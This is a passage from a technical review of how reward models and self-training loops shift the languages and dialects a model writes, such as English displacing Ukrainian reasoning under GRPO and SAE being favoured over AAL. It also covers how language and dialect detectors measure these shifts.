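This is probably because English made up under 1% of its words at the start, which left GRPO very few English responses to reward. All seven runs that collapsed had started with at least 5% English words. So had four of the runs that did not collapse, so starting with some English seems to make collapse more likely, but not certain. The measure is also rough, since it counts unit abbreviations and labels such as "Step 1" as English. Qwen's Korean started at about 1% English and still collapsed once the problems were hard enough.

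The accuracy figures fit the ability view better. The collapsed runs gained 17 to 45 points, while the runs that kept their language gained 1 to 16.

Rewarding a model for accuracy does not always change the language it reasons in. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek when the question was in Greek, which the models had not done once in 1,000 earlier attempts. The researchers, who work for a company that releases Greek models, then trained one of the models further with a reward for accuracy, and it still reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time.

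By that stage the model produced little English reasoning for the reward to reinforce. Switching to English may also have done little to improve accuracy. The original model, which never reasoned in Greek, had scored 77.2% on the Greek questions, and the best fine-tuned version scored 76.5%. If a policy reasons about equally well in two languages, a reward for correct answers does not push it towards either one.

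Kirouane and Petrocheilos also retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy moved by 7.7 points. Park and colleagues give a single figure for each run, so their smaller accuracy gains could be noise. The language shares are probably more reliable, since all three retrained Greek models reasoned in Greek, whatever their accuracy.

### Answer checkers can favour a language too

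The argument so far assumes that a check on the final answer treats every language alike. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) tested this with a checker that accepts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly. They sampled eight responses to each of 80 maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and compared the checker's verdicts with those of a more careful checker that ignores formatting.

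The exact-match checker rejected 64% of Qwen3-8B's correct Japanese answers, compared with 12% of its correct English answers and 7% of its correct Chinese ones. In 307 of the 308 rejected Japanese cases, the model had put the number in angle brackets, which it did mainly in Japanese. For two other models, English was the worst-affected language because they tended to wrap their English answers in bold or mathematical markup.

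A quirk like this can make a modest ability gap look much larger. Qwen3-8B solved 95% of the English problems and 75% of the Japanese ones, a ratio of about 1.3. With the checker's mistakes included, 83% of the English responses and 27% of the Japanese ones would earn a reward, a ratio of about 3.1. If English and Japanese responses to the same prompt earned rewards at those rates, the policy would move toward English much faster than it would from the ability gap alone.

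The Ukrainian result still holds, because Park and colleagues measured accuracy with software that parses mathematical expressions, which is less sensitive to formatting. But a developer who wants a language-neutral reward has to check that correct answers pass at the same rate in every language. This problem is at least easy to fix, since removing everything except the number would have made 95% of the rejected Japanese answers pass.

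### Using the gap to improve the weaker language

If a model answers better in English than in German, translating its English answer into German may give a better result than having it answer in German directly. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a self-training loop on this idea. The loop needs no reward model because it takes the answer first written in the stronger language to be the better one.

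Each round has four steps:

1. The policy answers the same prompts in English and in the weaker languages.
2. It translates its English answers into the weaker languages, and answers from the weaker languages into English.
3. For a German prompt, the translated English answer counts as preferred and the policy's own German answer as rejected. For an English prompt, the original English answer counts as preferred and the one translated from German as rejected.
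4. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answers. The updated policy starts the next round.

The assumption holds only on average. When GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair, its choice matched the assumed ranking for 74% of Russian pairs and 70% of German ones, but only 57% of Spanish ones. The gaps in score between the two answers were widest in the languages where the model was weakest. In Russian, GPT-4 gave the model's own answers an average of 2.2 out of 10 and the translated ones 7.8, partly because the model often replied to Russian prompts in the wrong language.

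The team ran two rounds on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 prompts in five languages. The table shows how often the model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.9% | 18.1% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| After round 1 | 30.1% | 21.8% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| After round 2 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 19.3% | 16.0% | 20.3% | 22.2% |

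The average rose by 6.1 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second, although Spanish and German fell slightly in the second. Accuracy on maths problems in the same five languages rose from 52% to 62% and then to 63%. English also improved, presumably because the model learned to avoid the faults in the answers translated into English.

The same kind of ability gap that removed Ukrainian in one loop raised the quality of Russian in another. The outcomes differed because an English response to a Ukrainian prompt could win in the GRPO runs. In the loop that improved Russian, both answers in a pair are supposed to be in the language of the prompt, so switching to English brings no advantage. The share of Russian maths problems that the model answered in the wrong language fell from 7.6% to 0.4%.

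The process also tends to slow itself down as the weaker languages catch up, because the policy's own answers get closer in quality to the translated ones and the pairs contain less to learn from. Yang, Wu and colleagues saw this after the first round in the languages where the gap had been widest. By contrast, a fixed preference for SAE would stay the same size however good the AAL answers became.

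### From translated answers to a policy's own best answers

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* that preference signals derived from translation, including those in their own earlier method, can introduce artefacts and distort the preferences.

In the new method, the policy instead generates ten answers to each prompt in a language such as French. A model tuned on English preferences then scores them with the DPO formula. For scoring, the prompt is in English, with an added instruction to answer in French. The resulting rankings matched GPT-4o's judgments 66% of the time on average across five languages. The rate was 59% when the prompt stayed in its own language, and 52%, little better than chance, when the team translated the answers into English before scoring them.

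After two rounds, the average win rate had risen 12.7 points. The gain was 6.0 points on a version of the test that corrects for answer length, so some of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses a separate reward model. A policy wrote 64 responses to each prompt in each of seven European languages, including English. A reward model built on the multilingual Qwen3, but trained only on English preferences, scored them all. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one. The response closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt became the rejected one, because earlier work in English had found that this trains better than using the lowest-scoring one.

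A language offset doesn't affect rankings within a prompt, so the method only needs a reward model that ranks better responses above worse ones within each language.

The researchers ran one round on two models. After joint training in all seven languages, EuroLLM-9B scored at or above its starting level in six of them on a set of structured tests, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. The smaller aya-3B did so in four. All of these changes were small, between −1.3 and +1.2 points.

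The gains were clearer in open-ended writing. One judge preferred the trained EuroLLM-9B to the original in 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the trained aya-3B in 56% to 66%. A second judge favored the trained aya-3B less often and slightly preferred the original in Danish and English. EuroLLM-9B also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when trained on each language separately.

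One comparison bears directly on self-training loops. Fine-tuning aya-3B on only the best-of-K response lowered its structured test scores in all seven languages, by 4.5 to 10.5 points. Another version did much less harm with the same reward model, the same responses and the same preferred responses among them. The reward model's preferences therefore can't be the whole reason for the drop, and how the policy learns from a selection evidently matters too.

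The other comparison is between scoring responses once and scoring new ones throughout training. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tried continuous scoring in Danish, and the model stayed within 0.2 points of where it started, while scoring once raised it by about 0.6. They suggest that continuous scoring creates a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's biases. That would support the worry about repeated filtering, but they tested only one language, used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and did not measure the biases. They call the result suggestive, which seems right.

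### Gains and losses across eleven languages

Ability in one language also depends on what a model learns in others. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on logic, maths and other puzzles. They did a separate run for each of eleven languages, including English, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili, and tested every trained model in the other ten.

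Each run rewarded correct answers and gave them a bonus if the model reasoned in a chosen language, either English or the language of the prompt. Because of this bonus, the study doesn't show how a language-neutral reward would affect a model's choice of language, but it does show how training in one language affects ability in the others. The results below come from the runs that rewarded English reasoning.

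Most of the benefit of training in one language carried over to others. French training raised scores on French puzzles by an average of 25.6 points, and Spanish training raised them by 24.6. English was often not the best training language, and for two of the models, Bengali training helped Chinese scores more than training in any other foreign language did. Swahili depended more on its own data. Swahili training raised Swahili scores by 32 points, compared with 21 for Telugu training and 17 for English. On kinds of puzzle that the models had not trained on, average gains were smaller, roughly 5 to 11 points, but positive for every pair of languages.

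Some severe losses don't show in the averages, particularly in difficult maths. The table shows changes in accuracy on maths tests in languages other than the training language, averaged over the eleven training languages.

| Model | Easy maths | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +59.9 points | +14.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | +11.9 points | +2.4 points |
| SmolLM3-3B | +19.1 points | −1.2 points |
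| Qwen3-4B | +0.5 points | −20.7 points |

Qwen3-4B had already been through its developer's later training stages, so it had more ability to lose than the base version. Its accuracy on hard maths fell by more than half, but its easy maths scores did not reveal the decline. Training on English prompts mostly avoided the problem. In a narrower case, Qwen3 models trained in Swahili or Telugu became much worse at puzzles involving English text when the researchers posed the puzzles in other languages, but they did as well as before in the language of training.

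A developer who tested only the training language could miss such losses. If ability decides which language prevails, these losses could also cause another shift in a later loop, though Dobler and colleagues did not test that. They ran each setting with a single seed and the same recipe, and left out the KL penalty, which might have limited the losses.

### Beyond maths and reasoning text

Most of what people ask a chatbot to write has no answer key, so results from maths training may not apply to it. Park and colleagues partly tested how far these results extend by giving the Korean-trained Qwen models general-knowledge questions in Korean. The version trained only on GSM8K wrote 72% of its words in Korean, compared with 23% for the version trained on harder maths, so a habit learned in maths can spread to other subjects. Those questions still had right answers, however. Neither Park and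 colleagues nor Dobler and colleagues tested open-ended writing, so a model that reasons about algebra in English might still write a condolence letter in Korean.

Another objection is that reasoning text is not the final reply. The distinction matters little for the models in the Ukrainian experiment, because they write their reasoning and answer as one text. Park and colleagues describe full collapse as a switch in both. They give examples, including a Japanese question about flowers in a vase that a model answered entirely in English, but no separate count for final replies. Many newer models keep their reasoning apart from the reply, so they could reason in English and still answer in the user's language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos argue that this would still be a loss, since users could not read or check the reasoning behind an answer. Developers can also use a language-consistency reward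 to keep the policy in the user's language, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

The objection about style and culture has the least evidence on either side. A German answer modelled on an English one may be grammatical but still sound foreign, or give advice that suits an American reader. In the 2024 method, every preferred answer in German, French, Spanish or Russian began as an English one. Yang, Wu and colleagues reply that language models translate fluently, and that a different translation system produced their test questions, so the model could not benefit from matching a translator's quirks. They did not test either point. GPT-4's judgments can't settle this, because GPT-4o is known to tend to prefer machine translation to human writing. The gains in maths accuracy are more reliable evidence because they don't depend on a judge's taste.

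CroCo avoids translated answers, but it uses prompts translated from English and a reward model trained only on English preferences. That model could still favour the answers that sound most like good English ones. Both teams used language models to judge open-ended writing. A direct test would be to have native speakers compare answers from before and after training and say which they would expect from someone in their own country.

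The Ukrainian run shows that a language can disappear without a biased scorer, but these experiments don't show that ability matters *more* than taste. In a loop with a reward model, both effects go into the same score. If an AAL response loses half a point because the policy wrote it badly and another half because the reward model penalizes AAL, selection responds to the full point, and the developer can't tell from the score how much each effect contributed. To separate them, researchers would need AAL and SAE responses of equal quality, as judged by AAL speakers.

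For dialects, even the size of the ability gap is uncertain. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang varied only the dialect of the problem. A reward for correct answers would push a policy toward SAE only if the policy solved more problems when it wrote its own reasoning in SAE, and none of these studies measured whether that happens.

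## Which score gaps can reach the training data

Mire and colleagues found that reward models favour Standard American English (SAE), Yang found no consistent direction, and Zhou and colleagues found that Greek and Hindi score higher than English. Each study changed a different part of the reward model's input, so these results don't necessarily conflict. A selection rule is sensitive to only some of those changes, so the same gap can determine which outputs enter the training data under one rule and have no effect under another.

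### Adding a constant to every score

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one Ukrainian prompt, and a reward model scores them 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.0. If the reward model added three points to anything in Ukrainian, all four scores and their average would rise by three. Best-of-K selection would still pick the response that originally scored 2.0, and GRPO's advantages would stay the same because GRPO subtracts the group average.

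| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.39 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |
| Score with 3 added to all four | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.39 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |
| Score with 1 taken off A alone | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GRPO advantage | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.11 | −1.65 |

In the last two rows, A is instead the only response in a variety that the reward model marks down by one point. A drops to second place, so best-of-K discards it. GRPO still makes A more likely, but only 40% as strongly.

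The cancellation holds for any constant $c$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$(r_i + c) - \text{mean}(r_1 + c,\dots,r_G + c) = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Other common methods have the same property. Iterated preference tuning uses only the order of the responses, which a constant doesn't change. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so adding a constant to every score multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to one. PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the score, which will come to include the constant.

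A language offset therefore matters only when the candidates for one prompt are in different varieties or when the selection rule compares scores across prompts.

### Rules that compare across prompts

Lambert points out that keeping the best response and keeping the top fraction overall are the same rule when there is only one prompt. With two prompts, they can give very different results. If we add an English prompt whose four responses score 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.0 to the four Ukrainian responses with their three extra points, best-of-K keeps one response in each language. Keeping the best half of all eight responses selects all four Ukrainian ones, including the worst, and no English ones. A global threshold of 2.5 has the same result.

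The effect on the policy is less clear. The next round would train it on more Ukrainian, but that data would not directly train it to answer English prompts in Ukrainian. It would learn to do that only if the extra training on Ukrainian prompts also changed how it responds to English ones.

Reinforcement learning can also preserve an offset between languages. Lambert describes a common step called whitening, which rescales rewards or advantages to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. If developers do this across a mixed-language batch instead of within each prompt, the offset remains. Suppose a batch is half Ukrainian and half English, the offset is three points in favor of Ukrainian, and scores within each language have a standard deviation of one. After whitening, the offset raises every Ukrainian response's score by about 0.8 and lowers every English response's score by the same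 amount.

Most of that push is noise, though. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt have to add up to one, so pushing up whatever the policy happens to sample doesn't move it in any particular direction on average. The offset does weaken the learning signal, because it raises the standard deviation of the batch from 1 to 1.8. After rescaling, real differences in quality count for only 55% as much as before.

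A language can gain influence in training through token counts even when scores do not favour it. Zhou and colleagues note that tokenizers split the same content into more pieces in a less familiar language. Standard GRPO weights each response equally in the training loss, but Lambert also describes a variant that weights each *token* equally. Under that variant, a response with twice as many tokens as its English counterpart would have twice the influence.

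Length limits could have the opposite effect. Developers often cap response length and penalise the policy for exceeding the cap, and an answer in a language that needs more tokens reaches the cap sooner. If the policy sometimes answers in English when prompted in that language, the English answers are more likely to avoid the penalty. Both effects are inferred from how the methods work, not from experiments.

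### What each study varied

| Study | Prompt | Response | Kind of gap | Can it affect best-of-K, preference pairs or GRPO? | Can it affect a top fraction or global threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, fixed-prompt test | Same | SAE or AAL | Response-side gap | Yes, if one prompt has candidates in both dialects | Yes |
| Yang, reasoning problems | SAE or AAL | Same | Prompt-side gap | No, if it shifts all candidates equally | Yes |
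| Zhou and colleagues | Translated | Translated | Language offset | No, if all candidates are in the prompt's language and shift equally | Yes |

In the most relevant of their comparisons, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the dialect of the reply. Across SAE and African American Language (AAL) prompts, the effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.96 in favour of SAE. Their better-known range, which goes up to 1.03, comes from a comparison of SAE and AAL texts. They don't specify in describing it whether the prompt stayed the same, so the fixed-prompt figures are the safer guide to selection.

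Yang did the reverse, changing the dialect of the problem and keeping the answer the same. The two scores belong to different prompts, so best-of-K never compares them. A reward model could take ten points off every answer to an AAL problem without changing which answer wins. Yang's mixed results are therefore compatible with a consistent penalty on replies *written* in AAL. (Yang's test of single words did keep the prompt the same, but the words differed in meaning as well as dialect.)

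The gap cancels exactly only if it is the same for every candidate. A reward model that misinterpreted an AAL question might take two points off the right answer and none off a wrong one, which could change which candidate scores highest. Yang scored one answer per problem, so the experiment can't detect this.

The offsets between languages also vary from item to item. Zhou and colleagues report that 18.8% of the variation in their centred scores comes from particular combinations of language and item. They analysed one response per prompt, so it is unclear how much of that 18.8% is shared by all responses to a prompt and therefore harmless. The rest would make the reward model pick the wrong Ukrainian response more often. By itself, that would lower the quality of the Ukrainian in the training data without replacing it with English.

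For languages, the important test would compare a Ukrainian reply with an equally good English reply to the same Ukrainian prompt. *Fairness or Fluency?* came closest, but it tested prompted judges on multiple-choice answers. The judges' preferences diverged when the question was not in English.

The loops behind Llama 2, Command A and Ministral 3 all rank responses to the same prompt. In loops like these, the response-side gap matters much more than the offset. The argument about dialects therefore depends heavily on the fixed-prompt results, which use rule-generated AAL that AAL speakers might not recognise as their own.

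### From effect sizes to selection odds

If the effect size of 0.7 is the mean score difference between paired texts divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and the differences are normally distributed, the SAE version scores higher than the AAL version in about 76% of pairs.

But a policy doesn't write twins. It writes several different answers, one with a better example, another with a mistake, and those differences in content move the score too. A paired comparison removes them on purpose, which is good for detecting a preference and misleading for predicting who wins. To put them back, let $d$ be the paired effect size, and let $c$ be the spread of the content differences between candidates, divided by the spread of the differences between twins. If the two are independent, then

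$$P(\text{SAE wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table applies this to the lowest and highest fixed-prompt effect sizes and to 0.7.

| Paired effect size | Twins with identical content | Content differences equally spread | Content differences spread three times as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 63% | 59% | 54% |
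| 0.70 | 76% | 69% | 59% |
| 0.96 | 83% | 75% | 62% |

If the spread were three times as large, the 76% would fall to about 59%. Suppose a policy writes 30% of its responses to a prompt in AAL and the developers choose between two candidates. AAL responses would make up 19% of those selected at the 76% rate and 26% at the 59% rate.

Increasing the number of candidates restores some of the selection pressure against AAL. With 16 candidates instead of two, and the same wide spread of content, AAL responses would make up only about 20% of the winners, because the winner now comes from the top end of the scores, where even a small average gap leaves noticeably fewer AAL responses.

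The factor of three is an illustration. A developer could measure the actual factor by having the reward model score several responses to each prompt and comparing their spread with the spread between twins. It would also help to know how Mire and colleagues calculated their effect sizes. If they divided by the ordinary spread of scores instead of the spread of the paired differences, the effect size of 0.7 would already account for differences in content, and the SAE response would score higher at least 69% of the time when the two responses were written independently.

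### Varieties the policy hardly writes

A score gap affects a variety only if that variety appears among the candidates. Lambert reports that successful rejection sampling has used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. If a policy answers a prompt in AAL once in 100 attempts, ten samples will include an AAL response about 10% of the time, and thirty samples about 26% of the time. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, those figures fall to about 1% and 3%.

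Some developers, however, pool candidate responses from several models, as Cohere did for Command A. One model that still writes in a dialect would be enough to keep that dialect among the candidates, and the reward model could then favour it or filter it out.

For most policies, the more important question is probably why the variety was missing from the candidates to begin with.

### The stage at which dialect gaps appeared

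*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares released base models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families with released versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and after preference tuning.

The dialect test used transcripts of a word game between speakers of US, Indian or Nigerian English. One player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The model read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word.

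The base models did about equally badly in all three dialects, with roughly 5% correct for Llama and 8% for Mistral. One round of supervised fine-tuning on Mistral added 29 points in US English, 20 in Nigerian English and 15 in Indian English. Another, which produced OpenChat, added 36, 28 and 20 points respectively. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before fine-tuning to as much as 17 afterward.

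Preference tuning changed much less. It significantly improved one model, Zephyr, in US English. None of the changes were significant for Starling, which started from OpenChat and was trained against a reward model, though its largest fall was in Nigerian English.

The fine-tuning data mattered for other languages too. About 13% of Tülu 2's fine-tuning data was not in English, which its developers had not intended, and the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, and Zephyr got significantly worse at extracting answers from passages in six of the nine.

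This evidence counts against reward models being the main cause, but it has limits. The word game tests whether a model understands a dialect, not whether it writes in it. Ryan and colleagues also used models that others had trained, so they couldn't change one training stage while keeping the rest the same.

The training stages are also harder to separate in a self-training loop than in these models. Rejection sampling ends with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses that a reward model has chosen. Some of the fine-tuning data in the study also came from other chatbots, which may have had preference tuning themselves. A reward model can therefore contribute to a gap that appears during supervised fine-tuning.

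### A strong preference that did not spread

Ryan and colleagues also tested the Starling reward model directly. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", had ChatGPT write a reply template for each, and checked the templates by hand. They filled in each template with 181 country names and had the reward model score every version. They then ranked the countries by score for each question, reversed the rankings for questions about something bad, and averaged the results.

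The reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries, with only Morocco ranked higher. Its ranking also closely matched US adults' opinions of the countries in a Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023.

Selection could act on this response-side gap, because the question stays the same and only the country in the reply changes. But the policy trained against this reward model ranked the countries much as the other Mistral models did, including the base model, and its ranking correlated poorly with the reward model's.

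Ryan and colleagues think that questions like these were too rare in preference tuning for the reward model's opinions to have any effect. That is plausible, but the experiment leaves other explanations open. Rankings don't show how large the score gaps were, and small gaps would be lost among differences in content. The researchers also inferred each policy's ranking from how well it predicted the replies rather than from the answers it wrote, so a modest change in those answers might not show up.

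### A strong preference that did

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, got the opposite result with bold text and lists. They trained a reward model on ordinary preference data without either format, then mixed in a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version winning. Pairs favouring bold made up 0.7% of the mix and pairs favouring lists 1.4%. That was enough for the reward model to prefer bold text in 83% of matched pairs and lists in 80%. The highest effect size in the fixed-prompt dialect comparison, 0.96, would also correspond to an 83% win rate.

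They first used this reward model to pick the best response from Llama 3 8B, without training it further. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of chosen responses with bold text increased from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

The nine-point rise is small for a choice among 256 candidates, given that the reward model prefers bold text five times out of six. The odds of bold text rose by a factor of only 1.4. If content had made no difference, nearly every winner would have had bold text. The conversion from effect sizes predicts this dilution, but there may be another cause too. Llama probably uses bold text almost always on some prompts and almost never on others, which leaves few candidates that differ in bold text on those prompts.

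Training on the selected responses had a far larger effect. The researchers started from another version of Llama 3 that hardly used bold text and gave each method the same number of reward scores.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, with all responses from the starting model | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO in three rounds, with fresh responses each time | 26.9% | 55.6% |
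| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

After its first round, on a third of the data, the three-round version produced about as much formatting as the one-round version did after training on all of it. So the extra growth came more from sampling the updated policy again than from the amount of data. The team also reset the KL reference to the latest policy each round, which lets a policy move further from its starting point.

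Because Zhang and colleagues planted this preference themselves, the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Five of the six ordinary reward models they tested also preferred bold text, four of them in more than 95% of matched pairs. Two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, without any planted preference, reached 41.5% and 7.9% bold text.

As bold text spread through the three-round model's output, the model's length-adjusted win rate on a standard test of chatbot answers rose from 10% to 33%, so a developer might well have missed the formatting change or not minded it.

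### Why formatting spread and opinions about countries did not

The training algorithm can't be the whole explanation, since Starling was trained with PPO and PPO also spread bold text. The most likely reason is that almost any answer can include bold text or a list, so the reward model's preference for them affects selection on thousands of prompts, all in the same direction. Its score for Slovenia matters only when a prompt asks about countries. Zhang and colleagues also note that a policy can add formatting more easily than it can improve the content. The two results are harder to compare than they seem, though, because one team counted what the policy wrote and the other used an indirect measure.

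Every response is in some dialect, just as every response has some formatting, but a choice between dialects, like an opinion about a country, comes up only on some prompts. Most policies always answer SAE prompts in SAE, so a preference for SAE changes nothing there. A policy is most likely to produce both AAL and SAE replies when the prompt is in AAL or asks for it. If such prompts are as scarce in the loop as AAL is in the preference data that Mire and colleagues checked, the reward model's preference would seldom affect training, and supervised fine-tuning would largely determine how the policy answers AAL speakers.

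Score gaps would be more likely to reach the training data in a loop with many AAL prompts, or with a multilingual policy that sometimes switches to English. In the CARB benchmark experiment, the choice of reward model affected how well a policy answered questions about culture, so content preferences can carry over to the policy in some settings.

The bold text result also shows that a rare feature can still spread. Bold text appeared in 0.4% of responses, so with five responses per prompt, only about 370 of the 20,000 prompts in the first round would have had even one candidate with it, assuming it was spread evenly. That was enough for bold text to start spreading because the reward model favoured it. A reward model that consistently favoured AAL replies might bring AAL back from a similarly low level, provided the policy still wrote it occasionally.

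## How the spread across rounds is measured

Zhang and colleagues could track the spread of bold text from round to round because it is easy to count. Dialects are harder to measure because many short replies in African American Language (AAL) contain nothing that distinguishes them from Standard American English (SAE), and software that identifies AAL may detect a respelled word but miss the grammar. A policy's language also changes when it trains on its own text without a reward model, so a falling share of AAL is weak evidence of the reward model's effect unless it is compared with training that doesn't use one.

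### What to record in each round

The variety share has to be measured twice per round, once among all candidate responses and once among the selected ones. If AAL makes up 30% of the candidates and 25% of the selected responses, selection has lowered its share by five percentage points. AAL's share of the next policy's candidates then shows how much of that drop remains after training.

It also matters which prompts produce the AAL, because best-of-K can only choose between dialects when a prompt's samples include both. An average over all prompts would hide this variation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had three model configurations continue 100 excerpts from real AAL conversations, 50 times each. A classifier found AAL features in only 5.0% to 7.5% of the continuations. Depending on the model,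 between 44 and 63 of the excerpts had no continuations with AAL features. The rest typically had them in two to four of the 50 continuations, but a handful had them in 46 to 49.

The share of replies a model writes in African American Language (AAL) can stay steady across rounds while their quality falls. If a policy still writes AAL 30% of the time but its AAL has turned into caricature, speakers are worse off. Researchers therefore need AAL speakers to compare replies from different rounds without knowing which round each reply came from. They also need to measure accuracy separately for each variety, using problems with known answers.

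The response-side score gap needs a fixed set of test pairs. A frozen reward model gives them the same scores every round, so one measurement is enough unless the developers retrain it. The same pairs can also track the policy $\pi_t$ in each round $t$:

$$g_t = \log \pi_t(y_{\text{SAE}} \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y_{\text{AAL}} \mid x)$$

If $g_t$ rises, the policy is moving toward SAE. Measuring $g_t$ requires no dialect detector, and it can detect a shift when AAL is already too rare to count in samples. But the measure is indirect, because a policy's probabilities for prepared replies may change more or less than the text it generates.

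### How language identification works and fails

Many language identifiers use fastText, a simple text classifier. It breaks each word into short strings of letters, adds up a learned vector for each string, and averages the results over the text. It then compares this average, $e$, with a vector $b_l$ for each language:

$$P(l \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(b_l \cdot e)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(b_{l'} \cdot e)}$$

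The average is reliable for a clean sentence in one language. It is less reliable for short texts, which contain little evidence of their language, and for mixed texts, where a higher probability for one language lowers the total left for the others because the probabilities must add up to one.

*Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) measured the first problem in GlotLID, an identifier for more than 2,000 languages. GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences and 0.31 for single words. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Adding single words to the training data of a similar identifier raised the average for single words to 0.50.

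Informal and mixed-language text is difficult even for the best language identifiers. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight of them. ConLID, one of the strongest, had an F1 score of 94 on professionally translated sentences but only 59 on tweets. F1 combines the share of a system's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. For mixed sentences, the paper used each identifier's two most probable languages. The best result was for Basque and Spanish, where one system found both languages in 16% of sentences, and most results were near zero.

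MaskLID is better at identifying the languages in a mixed sentence. It finds the main language, removes the words that could plausibly belong to it, and runs the language identifier again on what is left. Using MaskLID with their improved identifier, Radoła and colleagues named exactly the right languages for 39% of mixed sentences and 96% of single-language ones in their development data.

In a self-training loop, a policy might add a few more English words to its Spanish replies each round. An ordinary language identifier could keep labelling the replies Spanish for several rounds and then switch to English, making a gradual change look sudden. The word ratio that Park and colleagues used avoids this problem, but only when the two languages have different alphabets.

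### How dialect detection works and fails

Some dialect detectors label or score a whole text, and others look for particular features, such as habitual *be*. When a feature is rare, high accuracy can be weak evidence that a detector of the second kind works. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.96 to 1.00 for rule-based detectors of seven AAL features. But in the conversations that De Timmerman and colleagues labelled by hand, habitual *be* occurs in only 14 of 500 turns, so a detector that never reported it would be 97% accurate.

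F1 is more informative because it penalises missed cases. On five features in those conversations, a classifier trained on AAL interviews had an F1 of 0.73, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.91 when it reasoned first and 0.69 when it didn't. De Timmerman and colleagues used the interview-trained classifier to score the continuations, despite Gemini's higher score with reasoning, because it was unrelated to the models that wrote them. In a self-training loop, the detector likewise needs to be independent of the policy.

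Any feature detector can miss a dialect in short replies. Of the 100 five-turn excerpts, 37 contained none of the five features, even though they came from AAL speakers talking to someone they knew well. The classifier found a feature in only 14% of the single turns that followed. A policy that wrote exactly like these speakers would therefore register as 14% AAL, so a policy's rate should be compared with the speakers' own rate rather than with 100%.

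Detector errors also make a decline look smaller than it is. If a detector catches a fraction $s$ of AAL replies and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others, a true share $p$ shows up as

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

If $s$ is 70% and $f$ is 5%, a fall in the true share from 30% to 3% appears as a fall from 24.5% to 7%. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, so people have to relabel a sample as the policy's writing changes.

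Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, show how badly different measures can disagree. They trained three models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. For the versions trained with GRPO, 80% of the reward came from a detector of dialect features and the rest from keeping the meaning. GRPO produced the highest density of these features in all three model families. But when people and a judge model compared Llama's replies, they found the GRPO version the least dialectal of three. A separate classifier recognised 36% of the GRPO-trained Qwen model's Indian English replies as Indian, compared with 76% for a version trained with DPO. (There were only 25 prompts, so each reply counts for four points.)

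The classifier was also unreliable. It had an F1 of 0.77 on its own test data, which came from sentiment and sarcasm tasks, but it labelled more than 80% of the Northern British replies as Australian. Two annotators per variety is a small panel, but speakers' judgements are still the best check on the automatic measures.

### Test pairs from rules and from speakers

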